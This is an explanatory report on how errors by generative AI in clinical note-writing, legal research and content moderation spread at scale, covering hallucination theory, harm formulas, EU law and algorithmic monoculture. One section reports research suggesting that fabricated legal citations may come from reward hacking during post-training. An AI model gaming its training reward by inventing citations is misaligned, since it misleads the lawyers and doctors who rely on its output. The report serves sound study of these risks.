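# Systemic risks from generative AI in healthcare, courts and content moderation: how small errors spread at scale

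## What generative AI does in hospitals, courts and platforms, and what makes a risk systemic

Generative AI models produce text, speech or images in response to an instruction. The most important ones for hospitals, courts and social media platforms are large language models, which work with text. They draft notes of medical consultations, suggest legal authorities, write first versions of court orders, and sort posts into those a platform keeps and those it removes. People made plenty of mistakes when they did this work, but now one model, with one set of faults, can do the same task for thousands of doctors, lawyers or moderators at once. An error rate that causes few problems in a single clinic may therefore harm many people across a health system. Such a risk is systemic in the ordinary sense that it concerns a whole sector or population.

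### Drafting, advising and deciding

The damage a wrong output can do depends partly on who can intervene before it takes effect. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines AI systems partly by their outputs, including "content, recommendations, or decisions" (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page). These terms match three roles fairly well.

A model drafts when it produces content for a person to sign. An AI scribe, for example, writes a clinical note from the audio of a consultation, and the doctor reads, corrects and signs it. A model advises when it gives a recommendation to someone who decides. A judge might ask a research tool which precedents bear on a motion, then weigh the answer and rule. A model decides when its output takes effect without anyone reviewing it first, as when a platform's software classifies a post as hate speech and removes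 it. A person may review the removal later if the post's author appeals.

The roles describe how a model is used, so the same model can fill all of them. One role can also turn into another in practice. A doctor who signs forty notes at the end of a shift without reading them has in effect left the content of the record to the AI scribe, whatever role the hospital's policy gives it.

### How a language model produces text

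A language model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its probabilities fit a very large collection of text. In post-training, they adjust the numbers again, using human ratings and automatically scored exercises among other things, so that the model follows instructions and gives useful answers. Many products also add a search tool and include its results in the text the model works from. The basic procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so false sentences can be as fluent as true ones.

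*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation for why false outputs persist as training improves, with one part for each stage of training. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

The part on pretraining starts from a task that is easier than writing: looking at a finished statement and judging whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge, because one can count every statement above a certain probability as valid and the rest as errors. If the judge is often wrong, the writer must be too. For a test set made half of valid statements and half of errors, Kalai and colleagues prove that

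error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. V/E is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and for a birthday there are 364 wrong dates. If the training text holds nothing from which to work the date out, the judge does little better than a coin toss, its error rate approaches one half, and the bound on the model's own error rate approaches 100%.

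The estimate of how many facts are like that relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often. But when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which appears less often, it gave three different wrong dates, despite being told to answer only if it knew.

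Errors can also come from mistakes in the training text or from a model that is poor at the task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Better models make fewer errors like this miscount. One-off facts are harder because the only safe output is "I don't know".

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly fails to because of how the field grades models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for that answer. Under such scoring, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune their models for high scores teach them to guess. A search tool helps, but when the search finds nothing, guessing still has the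 higher expected score.

OpenAI's proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than leaving a blank. Wei Xing replied, in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, that users would probably abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. That seems plausible for a consumer product, but the objection is weaker in a clinic or a courtroom, where an invented drug dose or precedent can do much more harm than the few minutes lost to a blank.

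Researchers also disagree about whether these errors are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise output "I don't know". Such a program would be safe but not very useful, so the practical question is how much usefulness a hospital or court would give up for more safety.

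### What the statistical account leaves open

The best-known AI error in legal work is the invented case, complete with party names and a volume number. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which introduced the argument about one-off facts, states that the argument gives no statistical reason for invented references, since publications tend to appear in training text more than once. These errors must have another cause, and post-training is the obvious candidate.

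*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific papers and medical literature to compare open models before and after post-training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Asking for citations, which a careful lawyer might do as a safeguard, also raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models; the effect of the request differed between the two groups by 47.8 percentage points. A third of the questions had no correct citation by design, and the models were smaller than the leading commercial ones, so these figures are not estimates of the rates in ordinary legal work. Naboulsi also leaves open whether reward hacking is the cause ("possibly, but not proven"), because a model that just follows the instruction to supply citations would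 produce the same pattern.

Language models can also make errors when they have the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a physicist in terms that fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, then add that this person did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because the link between Einstein and relativity is so strong in its training text that it outweighs the word "not". Across 2,925 questions of this type, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its settings. For many of the errors, the same model answered correctly when the researchers asked about the underlying facts one at a time. A tool that reads case files or patient histories may therefore give a wrong answer even when those records contain the right information.

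In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of ten small open models. This activity distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but for an average of 27% of the unanswerable ones, the models' internal calculation still favoured answering. A small add-on that used these internal signals improved the choice between answering and abstaining by 12.2 percentage points. The models therefore contain at least some of the information needed for a warning, and developers could make more use of it.

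Newer models do better on some tasks but hardly better on others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5, its main model of 2025, hallucinated significantly less but still did so. Invented software packages are easier to count, because a package either exists or does not. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024. Stronger models have come out since, and such figures go out of date quickly.

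### Fabrication, omission and wrong classification

"Hallucination" is the usual word for a plausible falsehood. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) gives the example of a citation to a paper on tick behaviour that did not exist, although its named authors were real experts in the field. A plainer word is "fabrication", meaning output that states something with no basis in the source or the world. Because a statement can be true without being supported by the source, *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* distinguishes errors against real-world facts from departures from the material or instructions the user supplied. For medical notes, the supplied material is the consultation itself, and fidelity to it matters most. A note that records clear lungs may be true of the patient but is still a fabrication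 if the doctor never listened to the patient's chest.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that "hallucination" should refer only to wrong answers that the model states with confidence, because these give the reader no cue to check. Of 24 researchers they surveyed, 23 agreed that expressed uncertainty is different from hallucination, but only 4 had separated the two in their own work. They also re-tested existing hallucination detection methods and found that these flagged admissions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. Such methods are of limited help to a doctor or a judge, because the text already warns the reader when it admits uncertainty.

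An omission is something important in the source that the output leaves out, such as an allergy the patient mentioned and the note lacks. Every sentence in such a note can be true, and a doctor cannot spot the omission by reading the note alone. The statistical account above explains little about omissions, because it counts an answer as an error if it contains a falsehood and treats leaving out details as one legitimate way to handle uncertainty. A scribe tuned on that principle could well produce fewer fabrications but more omissions.

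Models that sort typically fail by putting an item in the wrong category. A platform may remove a post that breaks no rule, or leave up a post that breaks one. Hospitals face the same error wherever they use software to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine.

### Systemic risk in two EU laws

European law uses "systemic risk" in two narrower senses. In the AI Act, it means a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, through either the models' reach or harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission adds that only a handful of companies develop such models.

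According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the voluntary code that accompanies the Act requires developers to always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks to public health and rights, but a model's tendency to hallucinate counts only as a possible source of risk. An AI scribe that drops allergies from the notes of several hundred clinics might never count as a systemic risk in this sense, particularly if it runs on a modest model.

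The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) ties the term "systemic risk" to the size of a platform instead. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Providers of services that reach it must assess the systemic risks arising from the design, functioning or use of the service, including its algorithms. The law lists damage to freedom of expression among these risks, so mass removal of lawful posts falls within the definition, but only on a very large platform. Only the ordinary sense of the term covers hospitals and courts as well as platforms.

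### From one error to harm across a sector

A wrong output leads to widespread harm through a chain of events: the model makes an error and repeats it, a checker misses it, someone acts on it, it is copied, and it is then found or not found. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she stopped taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and the AI scribe writes that she takes it. Other clinics use the same model, so the mistake recurs when their patients phrase things similarly. Her doctor skims the note and signs it. A month later, a doctor at another hospital relies on the note and withholds a drug that would have helped her.

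By then staff have also pasted the sentence into a referral letter, and the next scribe may draw on the old record when it drafts the new one. The OECD's *Risks and Unknowns* also warns of a "vicious cycle" in which developers train new models on the flawed output of earlier ones. An invented precedent can spread in much the same way from a brief into a court order, and from the order into the next brief. On a platform where the model itself decides what to remove, no one checks the decision before it takes effect.

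Someone may eventually notice the warfarin entry and correct it, but that repairs only one record. The other patients stay exposed until somebody carries out a look-back, which means tracing every note the model wrote while it had the fault and correcting the ones affected.

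## From an error rate to the number of people harmed

Four quantities determine how many patients a fault like the warfarin error harms. Their product gives an estimate:

H = N × e × (1 − d) × h

N is the number of outputs, such as the notes that scribes write in a year. The error rate e is the share of outputs with at least one error. The detection rate d is the share of faulty outputs that a checker catches before they take effect, so 1 − d is the share missed. The last factor, h, is the share of missed faulty outputs that harm someone.

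In an example with invented round numbers, AI scribes write 10 million notes a year, and 5% of them contain an error. Doctors catch 80% of the faulty notes, and 1% of the ones they miss harm a patient. That makes 500,000 faulty notes, 100,000 that are still wrong after a doctor signs them, and 1,000 harmed patients. A doctor who signs 5,000 notes a year would see one such patient every two years on average, and might well never connect the injury with the note.

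Because the formula contains 1 − d, even a small lapse in good checking can increase harm substantially. Harm halves if the doctors catch 90% of the faulty notes instead of 80%, and doubles if they catch 60%. Researchers can measure d by planting errors in notes and counting how many the reviewers find, but the result for one group of reviewers may not hold for another.

None of the factors is likely to be known exactly, and the uncertainties multiply. The next table, also illustrative, gives each factor a plausible-looking range.

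| | Least harm | Central | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate e | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Detection rate d | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Harmful share h | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Patients harmed per 10 million notes | 60 | 1,000 | 12,000 |

The error rate varies by a factor of 5, the share of errors missed by a factor of 4 and the harmful share by a factor of 10, so the result varies by a factor of 200. But all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If each range covers 90% of a log-normal distribution and the factors are independent, the 90% range for harm is about 180 to 4,100 patients, which is still a factor of 23. Knowing the error rate exactly would only reduce that to about 15, because most of the uncertainty comes from the harmful share.

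Independence is an optimistic assumption, though. Overworked staff may skim the notes they sign and also act on other people's notes without asking the patient, which would lower d and raise h in the same hospital. The formula also gives only an average. A thousand injuries could occur at a steady rate of three a day or all result from one bad software update.

### Harm with the system minus harm without it

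The 1,000 patients in the illustration are not yet an argument against AI scribes, because doctors who write their own notes make mistakes too. The comparison that matters is

net harm = N × [e₁(1 − d₁)h₁ − e₀(1 − d₀)h₀]

where 1 stands for notes with the scribe and 0 for notes without it. If the doctors' own notes would have harmed 1,200 patients, the scribe prevents 200 injuries on balance, even though investigators could trace 1,000 to it. If the doctors' notes would have harmed 700, it adds 300.

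Few studies compare AI's error rate with a human's on the same task. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared two notes for each of 97 recorded outpatient visits, one written by an AI scribe and one by a doctor working from the same recording. Specialists who didn't know which was which found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. The relevant figure for the scribe is therefore the difference of 11 percentage points, not the full 31%. The specialists still preferred the AI note more often (47% against 39%) and rated it more thorough. All five researchers had ties to Suki, the company that makes the scribe. The doctors who wrote the comparison notes had never met the patients, so their error rate may differ from that of a doctor in an ordinary clinic.

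Other comparisons of AI and human notes have mixed results. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) found that notes clinicians wrote from transcripts contained slightly more unsupported statements than the model's but fewer omissions. In a Veterans Health Administration study, human notes scored higher than AI scribes' notes in all five test cases, including 43.8 to 20.3 on a 50-point scale for a case of acute back pain, according to HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes*. UW Medicine (2026) reports that the scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The Veterans Health Administration study measured quality rather than error rates, and the two studies used different products, so whether a scribe increases or reduces harm overall may depend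 on the product.

For a platform, the harm without the system includes the harm from most threats and scams, which would stay up until someone reported them because people cannot read a billion posts. The harm with the system depends heavily on how rare threats and scams are.

### Why accurate software can remove mostly innocent posts

Suppose users publish 1 billion posts and 0.1% of them break a rule. The platform's software removes 95% of the violating posts and mistakenly removes 0.5% of the innocent ones. It therefore removes 950,000 of the 1 million violating posts and 4,995,000 of the 999 million innocent ones. Only 16% of the 5.9 million removed posts broke the rule.

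That 16% is the precision of the software, meaning the share of flagged items that truly violate the rule. In general,

precision = b × c / [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

where b is the base rate of violations, c is the share of violations caught and f is the share of innocent posts flagged. The software in the example classifies 99.5% of all posts correctly, and yet five out of six removals are mistakes. Catching every single violation would raise the precision only to 17%. If 1% of posts broke the rule instead of 0.1%, the same software would reach 66%. At the lower base rate, the platform would have to cut wrongful flags from 0.5% of innocent posts to below 0.1% before even half of its removals were right.

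When nobody checks a removal before it takes effect, d is zero, and all 5 million innocent posts disappear. The software in this example is wrong about 0.5% of posts and 84% of removals, so a company such as Meta that publishes an error rate needs to say what the rate is a percentage of.

Software that searches medical notes for mistakes has a similar problem. It raises many false alarms if real mistakes are rare, so somebody has to decide which of its findings count. How strictly they judge can change the error rate e more than which scribe is used.

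### Errors in the notes of three commercial scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, labelled A, B and C, on the same 142 consultations. These were 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated American outpatient visits and 40 scripts written by the researchers. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation and the others one each, 565 in total.

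Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compared each note with its transcript twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error on each of eleven passes and for any error on the twelfth. It reported 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of those 5,898, and a third model settled disagreements. This review confirmed 618 findings. Several passes often caught the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

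Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one confirmed error. The rates for the three scribes were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. Fox and colleagues advise against ranking the scribes by these rates, partly because Scribe A received written transcripts while B and C processed audio.

The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Clinicians who relied on this note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another 93 findings concerned invented names and sexes. In one case, the scribe gave a patient the name "Gemzar", which is a chemotherapy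 drug.

Scribe A repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient (53 findings). Scribes B and C turned phrases such as "yesterday" into calendar dates (44 findings) and described physical examinations in telephone consultations (42 findings). All three recorded planned tests as already done. In one consultation, a doctor proposed a thumb splint but immediately decided on an arm brace instead, and two scribes recorded the splint as fitted.

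Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the AI reviewers had confirmed. A physician who co-wrote the paper upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 findings that the AI reviewers had rated as important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. This suggests that the AI reviewers rejected many real errors. It could also mean that clinicians tend to agree with anything presented to them as an error, since the two rejected only 1 of 46 items.

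The 31.3% comes from test consultations, all in English, and no scribe had access to a patient record. In a real clinic, the record would normally supply the patient's name and sex, and the scribe would know the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The rate also depends on the mix of consultations, since it ranged from 43.4% of notes for the British recordings to 13.5% for scripts whose writer did not know about the traps planted in the others. The count omits errors that the first model did not propose or rated as unimportant. AI models did nearly all the reviewing, and the researchers ran the process only once. The researchers work for Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, but they used none of its products here.

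The study has no notes by doctors to compare with the scribes' notes. A companion paper by the same team, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), used AI models to audit 98 clinician-written notes from two of the same collections. The audit found that every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. The procedure was different, so these figures cannot serve as the baseline for the 31.3%, but they make it hard to treat any count of AI errors as evidence that human notes are better.

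### How the review instruction changes the error rate

The AI reviewers were instructed to reject a proposed error if they could defend doing so at all, and to reject it when in doubt. To test how much this instruction affected the results, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 proposed errors, under a less strict one. This time, the model had to confirm an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

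After the instruction changed, the share of proposed errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. It changed 902 verdicts from "reject" to "confirm" and none the other way. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of reviewer also mattered. GPT-5.5 on its own, under the original instruction, found errors in 54.8% of the same notes. If one vendor reports errors in 28% of notes and another reports 55%, a hospital therefore can't tell which scribe is better until it knows who counted the errors and how they did it.

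The instruction also affects which kinds of error seem common. Under the strict instruction, the reviewers confirmed 32.2% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements, which can usually be checked against the transcript, but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions, which require a judgment about what the note should have contained. Omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed findings, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. A developer who relied on the 23.1% figure would probably work on fabrications, while one who relied on the earlier audits would start with omissions.

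Augnito, a company that sells clinical documentation software, found a similar effect when it changed the definition of a hallucination. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge checked the claims in notes from 100 consultations. When the judge counted everything the transcript didn't directly state as a hallucination, the average rate was 35.2%. When it accepted paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, the rate was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. Suppose a patient describes burning pain after meals and months of daily ibuprofen, and the note lists a stomach ulcer as the likely diagnosis although the doctor never said so. Only the first standard counts that diagnosis as a hallucination.

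Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the second standard is right, and for synonyms and brand names it clearly is. But their second judge could also consult a database of medical terms, so the instruction may not account for the whole drop. The unspoken diagnosis is a harder case. It may be medically sound, but the note presents it as the doctor's own conclusion, and a doctor in a hurry may sign it without considering the alternatives. Fox and colleagues treat neither of their own two standards as correct and argue that nobody can interpret an error rate without knowing the procedure that produced it. That seems right for comparing products, but a hospital still has to choose a standard before deciding whether a scribe is good enough.

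### Counting sentences instead of notes

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. The lower figure matches the result of Asgari and colleagues, all of whom worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write 450 notes in 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no support in the transcripts. The notes also left out 1,712 sentences that the doctors considered clinically relevant, or 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts.

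A rate of 1.47% sounds far better than 31.3%, but the first is a share of sentences and the second a share of notes. The notes in the Asgari study averaged 29 sentences. If unsupported sentences fell at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 35%

The true share could be lower, because errors may cluster in a few notes. It cannot exceed 42%, which would require each of the 191 sentences to be in a different note. The omissions average almost four sentences per note. Most of the apparent gap between GPT-4 and the three commercial scribes can come from the unit used to count errors. This doesn't show that they are equally reliable, since the two teams counted different things under different rules.

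Kornblith (2025) reports results per summary, and they look much more like those of Fox and colleagues. Of 100 emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% omitted something relevant and 33% had no errors.

A scribe's error rate also depends on how the company sets it up, so a single figure for "GPT-4" averages over different versions. In the Asgari study, one change to the instructions cut major omissions across 25 notes from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Having the model first extract a list of facts and then write the note from it produced 25 major hallucinations.

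Mixing up units can badly distort an estimate of harm. If N is 10 million notes, using the 1.47% as e gives 147,000 faulty notes, whereas the converted rate of 35% gives 3.5 million. The harmful share h must also match the standard used to count errors. The gentler instruction in the Fox study multiplied the error rate by about 3.5, but the notes were the same, and so was the number of patients they would harm. If d is unchanged, h must therefore be about 3.5 times smaller. Combining the gentle count of errors with a value of h from the strict count overstates the harm by that factor.

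Estimates of how serious the errors are differ just as much. In the Asgari study, doctors judged that 44% of the unsupported sentences could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Fox and colleagues' AI grader rated 77% of the confirmed findings as critical, but two rounds of review had already removed most of the trivial ones. Kornblith reports an average potential-harm score of 0.57 out of 7, with three errors scoring 4 or more. These are all judgements of what an error could do. To estimate h, someone would have to follow the patients and find out what their doctors did with the notes.

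## Why many copies of a model, and different models, fail on the same cases

The harm estimate H is an average, so it is the same whether errors are scattered or clustered. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI scribes, and each scribe has a 2% chance of mishandling a particular kind of consultation, such as one in which the patient mentions stopping a drug. On average, 2 of the 100 scribes will mishandle it. The number will rarely be far from 2 if the scribes fail independently, but if all the hospitals use the same model, it will be close to 0 for most kinds of consultation and close to 100 for a few.

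The correlation between failures, ρ, is 0 when they are independent and 1 when the hospitals always fail together. For n sites that each fail with probability p, the number of failures has the variance

Var = n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average, np, doesn't depend on ρ. The part outside the square brackets is the variance if sites fail independently, here 100 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96. The bracket accounts for correlation between pairs of sites, and 100 sites form 4,950 pairs, so even a modest correlation raises the variance a lot. At ρ = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, and the variance rises to 99. The standard deviation in the table is the square root of the variance, roughly the typical distance from the average.

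| Correlation ρ | Average failures | Standard deviation | If one site fails, chance that another given site does too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 51% |
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation from 1.4 to 3.4.

### What bunching does to a person and to a second check

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to ten organisations, and each organisation wrongly rejects 2% of them. That makes 200 wrongful rejections, however they are distributed. If the organisations err independently, the rejections fall on about 183 people, nearly all of whom lose one option out of ten. If all ten use the same model, 20 people lose every option. A patient whose accent every AI scribe transcribes wrongly is in a similar position, as is a user whose dialect every platform misclassifies as abuse.

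Correlation also weakens a second model used as a check. Suppose both models have an error rate of 2%, and the checker misses an error exactly when it would have made the same one. If their errors are independent, the checker catches 98% of the faulty outputs and leaves 0.04% of all outputs wrong. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, it catches only 49% and leaves 1.02% wrong, about 25 times as many. A hospital that tested the two models separately would find a low error rate for each but would not detect the correlation.

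If two models err on the same case but give different answers, the disagreement can still alert someone. If they give the same wrong answer, comparing them gives no warning.

### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who plant a single crop can lose everything to one disease. Researchers borrowed the word "monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same model, or on models built from the same parts. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can do damage without a sudden shock, even if it is more accurate than the method each user had before.

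Their argument is easiest to see with two firms that hire in turn from the same applicants. If both use the same ranking, the second firm hires the applicant ranked second, even if the algorithm overrated that person. If the second firm makes its own assessment, it may spot a good applicant whom the first firm underrated. Each firm may gain by switching to the more accurate algorithm, yet the two together can end up with worse staff than if neither had switched.

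In 2022, a team led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford extended the idea from shared algorithms to products that share datasets or underlying models. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), the team conjectured that such products would repeatedly fail the same people. The researchers then tested this on nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, with 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every group of systems they examined, the products all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than their separate error rates would predict.

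They also looked at 656 images of skin lesions that three models and two dermatologists had assessed. The models failed or succeeded together more often than expected on darker skin, and they did so slightly less often than expected on light skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference. A second opinion from another model would therefore have been less useful to patients with darker skin.

### How often different models give the same wrong answer

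These systems predate today's language models. The largest test on language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used three datasets covering more than 350 models. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, covered 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and the one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, covered 349 models answering 12,032 questions. For the third dataset, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

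One study took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. On Helm, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Nearly all pairs agreed more often than they would have by chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though there is no publicly stated link between the two models.

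Sharing a developer or a design raised agreement between models by only a few percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to all of them.

More recent models show the same pattern on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of these errors came from questions that depended on a court ruling too recent for the training text, and others from questions that depended on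 a document the researchers had not supplied. Models also tended to pick a concrete, plausible option when the right answer was "none of the above". A lawyer who checks one chatbot's answer with another would encounter the same gaps.

Models may fail on the same questions because the questions are hard, rather than because the models resemble each other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the original study. On Helm, the excess correlation shrank sharply once they allowed for difficulty, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, some of it remained, and the models fell into clusters that seemed to match their developers and families.

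Jo and colleagues show that the correction can hide faults that all the models share. Their method infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a shared fault looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared uncorrelated. The correlation emerged only as they added models from other companies. For Helm, they conclude that the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

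Why models fail on the same cases affects a hospital's or court's choice of remedy more than the size of its risk. A checking model that fails on the same cases is a poor check, whatever the reason. But if the cases are hard for every language model, buying the checker from another company won't help much, and the hospital or court would do better to send such cases to a person or check them against a reliable source. If the models share a fault from their training, a model trained differently might catch the errors.

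Multiple-choice questions are also a narrow test, since a medical note or a legal brief can go wrong in many more ways than a question with four or ten options. There is some evidence of similarity in free text. The Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school, reports research in which different models gave similar responses to open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time. However, similar style doesn't imply the same factual errors.

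### How often every model rejects the same person

When firms use similar models, the same applicants may be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had independently picked a quarter of the applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. The researchers point out that some of the excluded applicants may just have been a poor fit for the job.

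*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, which Mila Gorecki and Moritz Hardt presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reached a milder conclusion. They compared 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions, and found that people were rarely rejected with no recourse. Changing the instructions produced some variety even with a single model.

Both studies find that models are similar, but their results differ on how often this leaves a person with no favourable decision. Part of the difference may arise because each simulated firm rejected three quarters of the applicants, and such a strict cut-off makes rejection by every firm much more likely.

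*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million real applications that pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, had scored for 156 employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, the share of applicants whom every firm turned down was what one would expect if the firms had decided independently.

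The researchers also ran about 940 applicants through 495 pymetrics models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. Some model would therefore have recommended each person, as expected from Gorecki and Hardt's result, but a real applicant is never assessed by most of those models. Applicants would need to try for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. These models score games and don't process language. The company also reuses each person's results for up to 330 days, so some of the correlation probably comes from the shared data and not the algorithms.

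Some researchers, including Raghavan, who co-developed the 2021 theory, also object in principle to the worry about exclusion. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the number of jobs determines how many people are left without one. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They accept that the argument fails if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, because then a shared algorithm does leave more people out.

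The case with a fixed number of jobs may fit hiring, but content moderation looks much more like the case with a fixed score, because banning one user doesn't free a place for another. If all platforms used the same classifier, more people would lose access to all of them. Patients and litigants have even less choice, because each usually deals with one hospital's scribe or one court. For them, the main harm from similar models is that a second model offers less protection.

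### Why adding models stops helping

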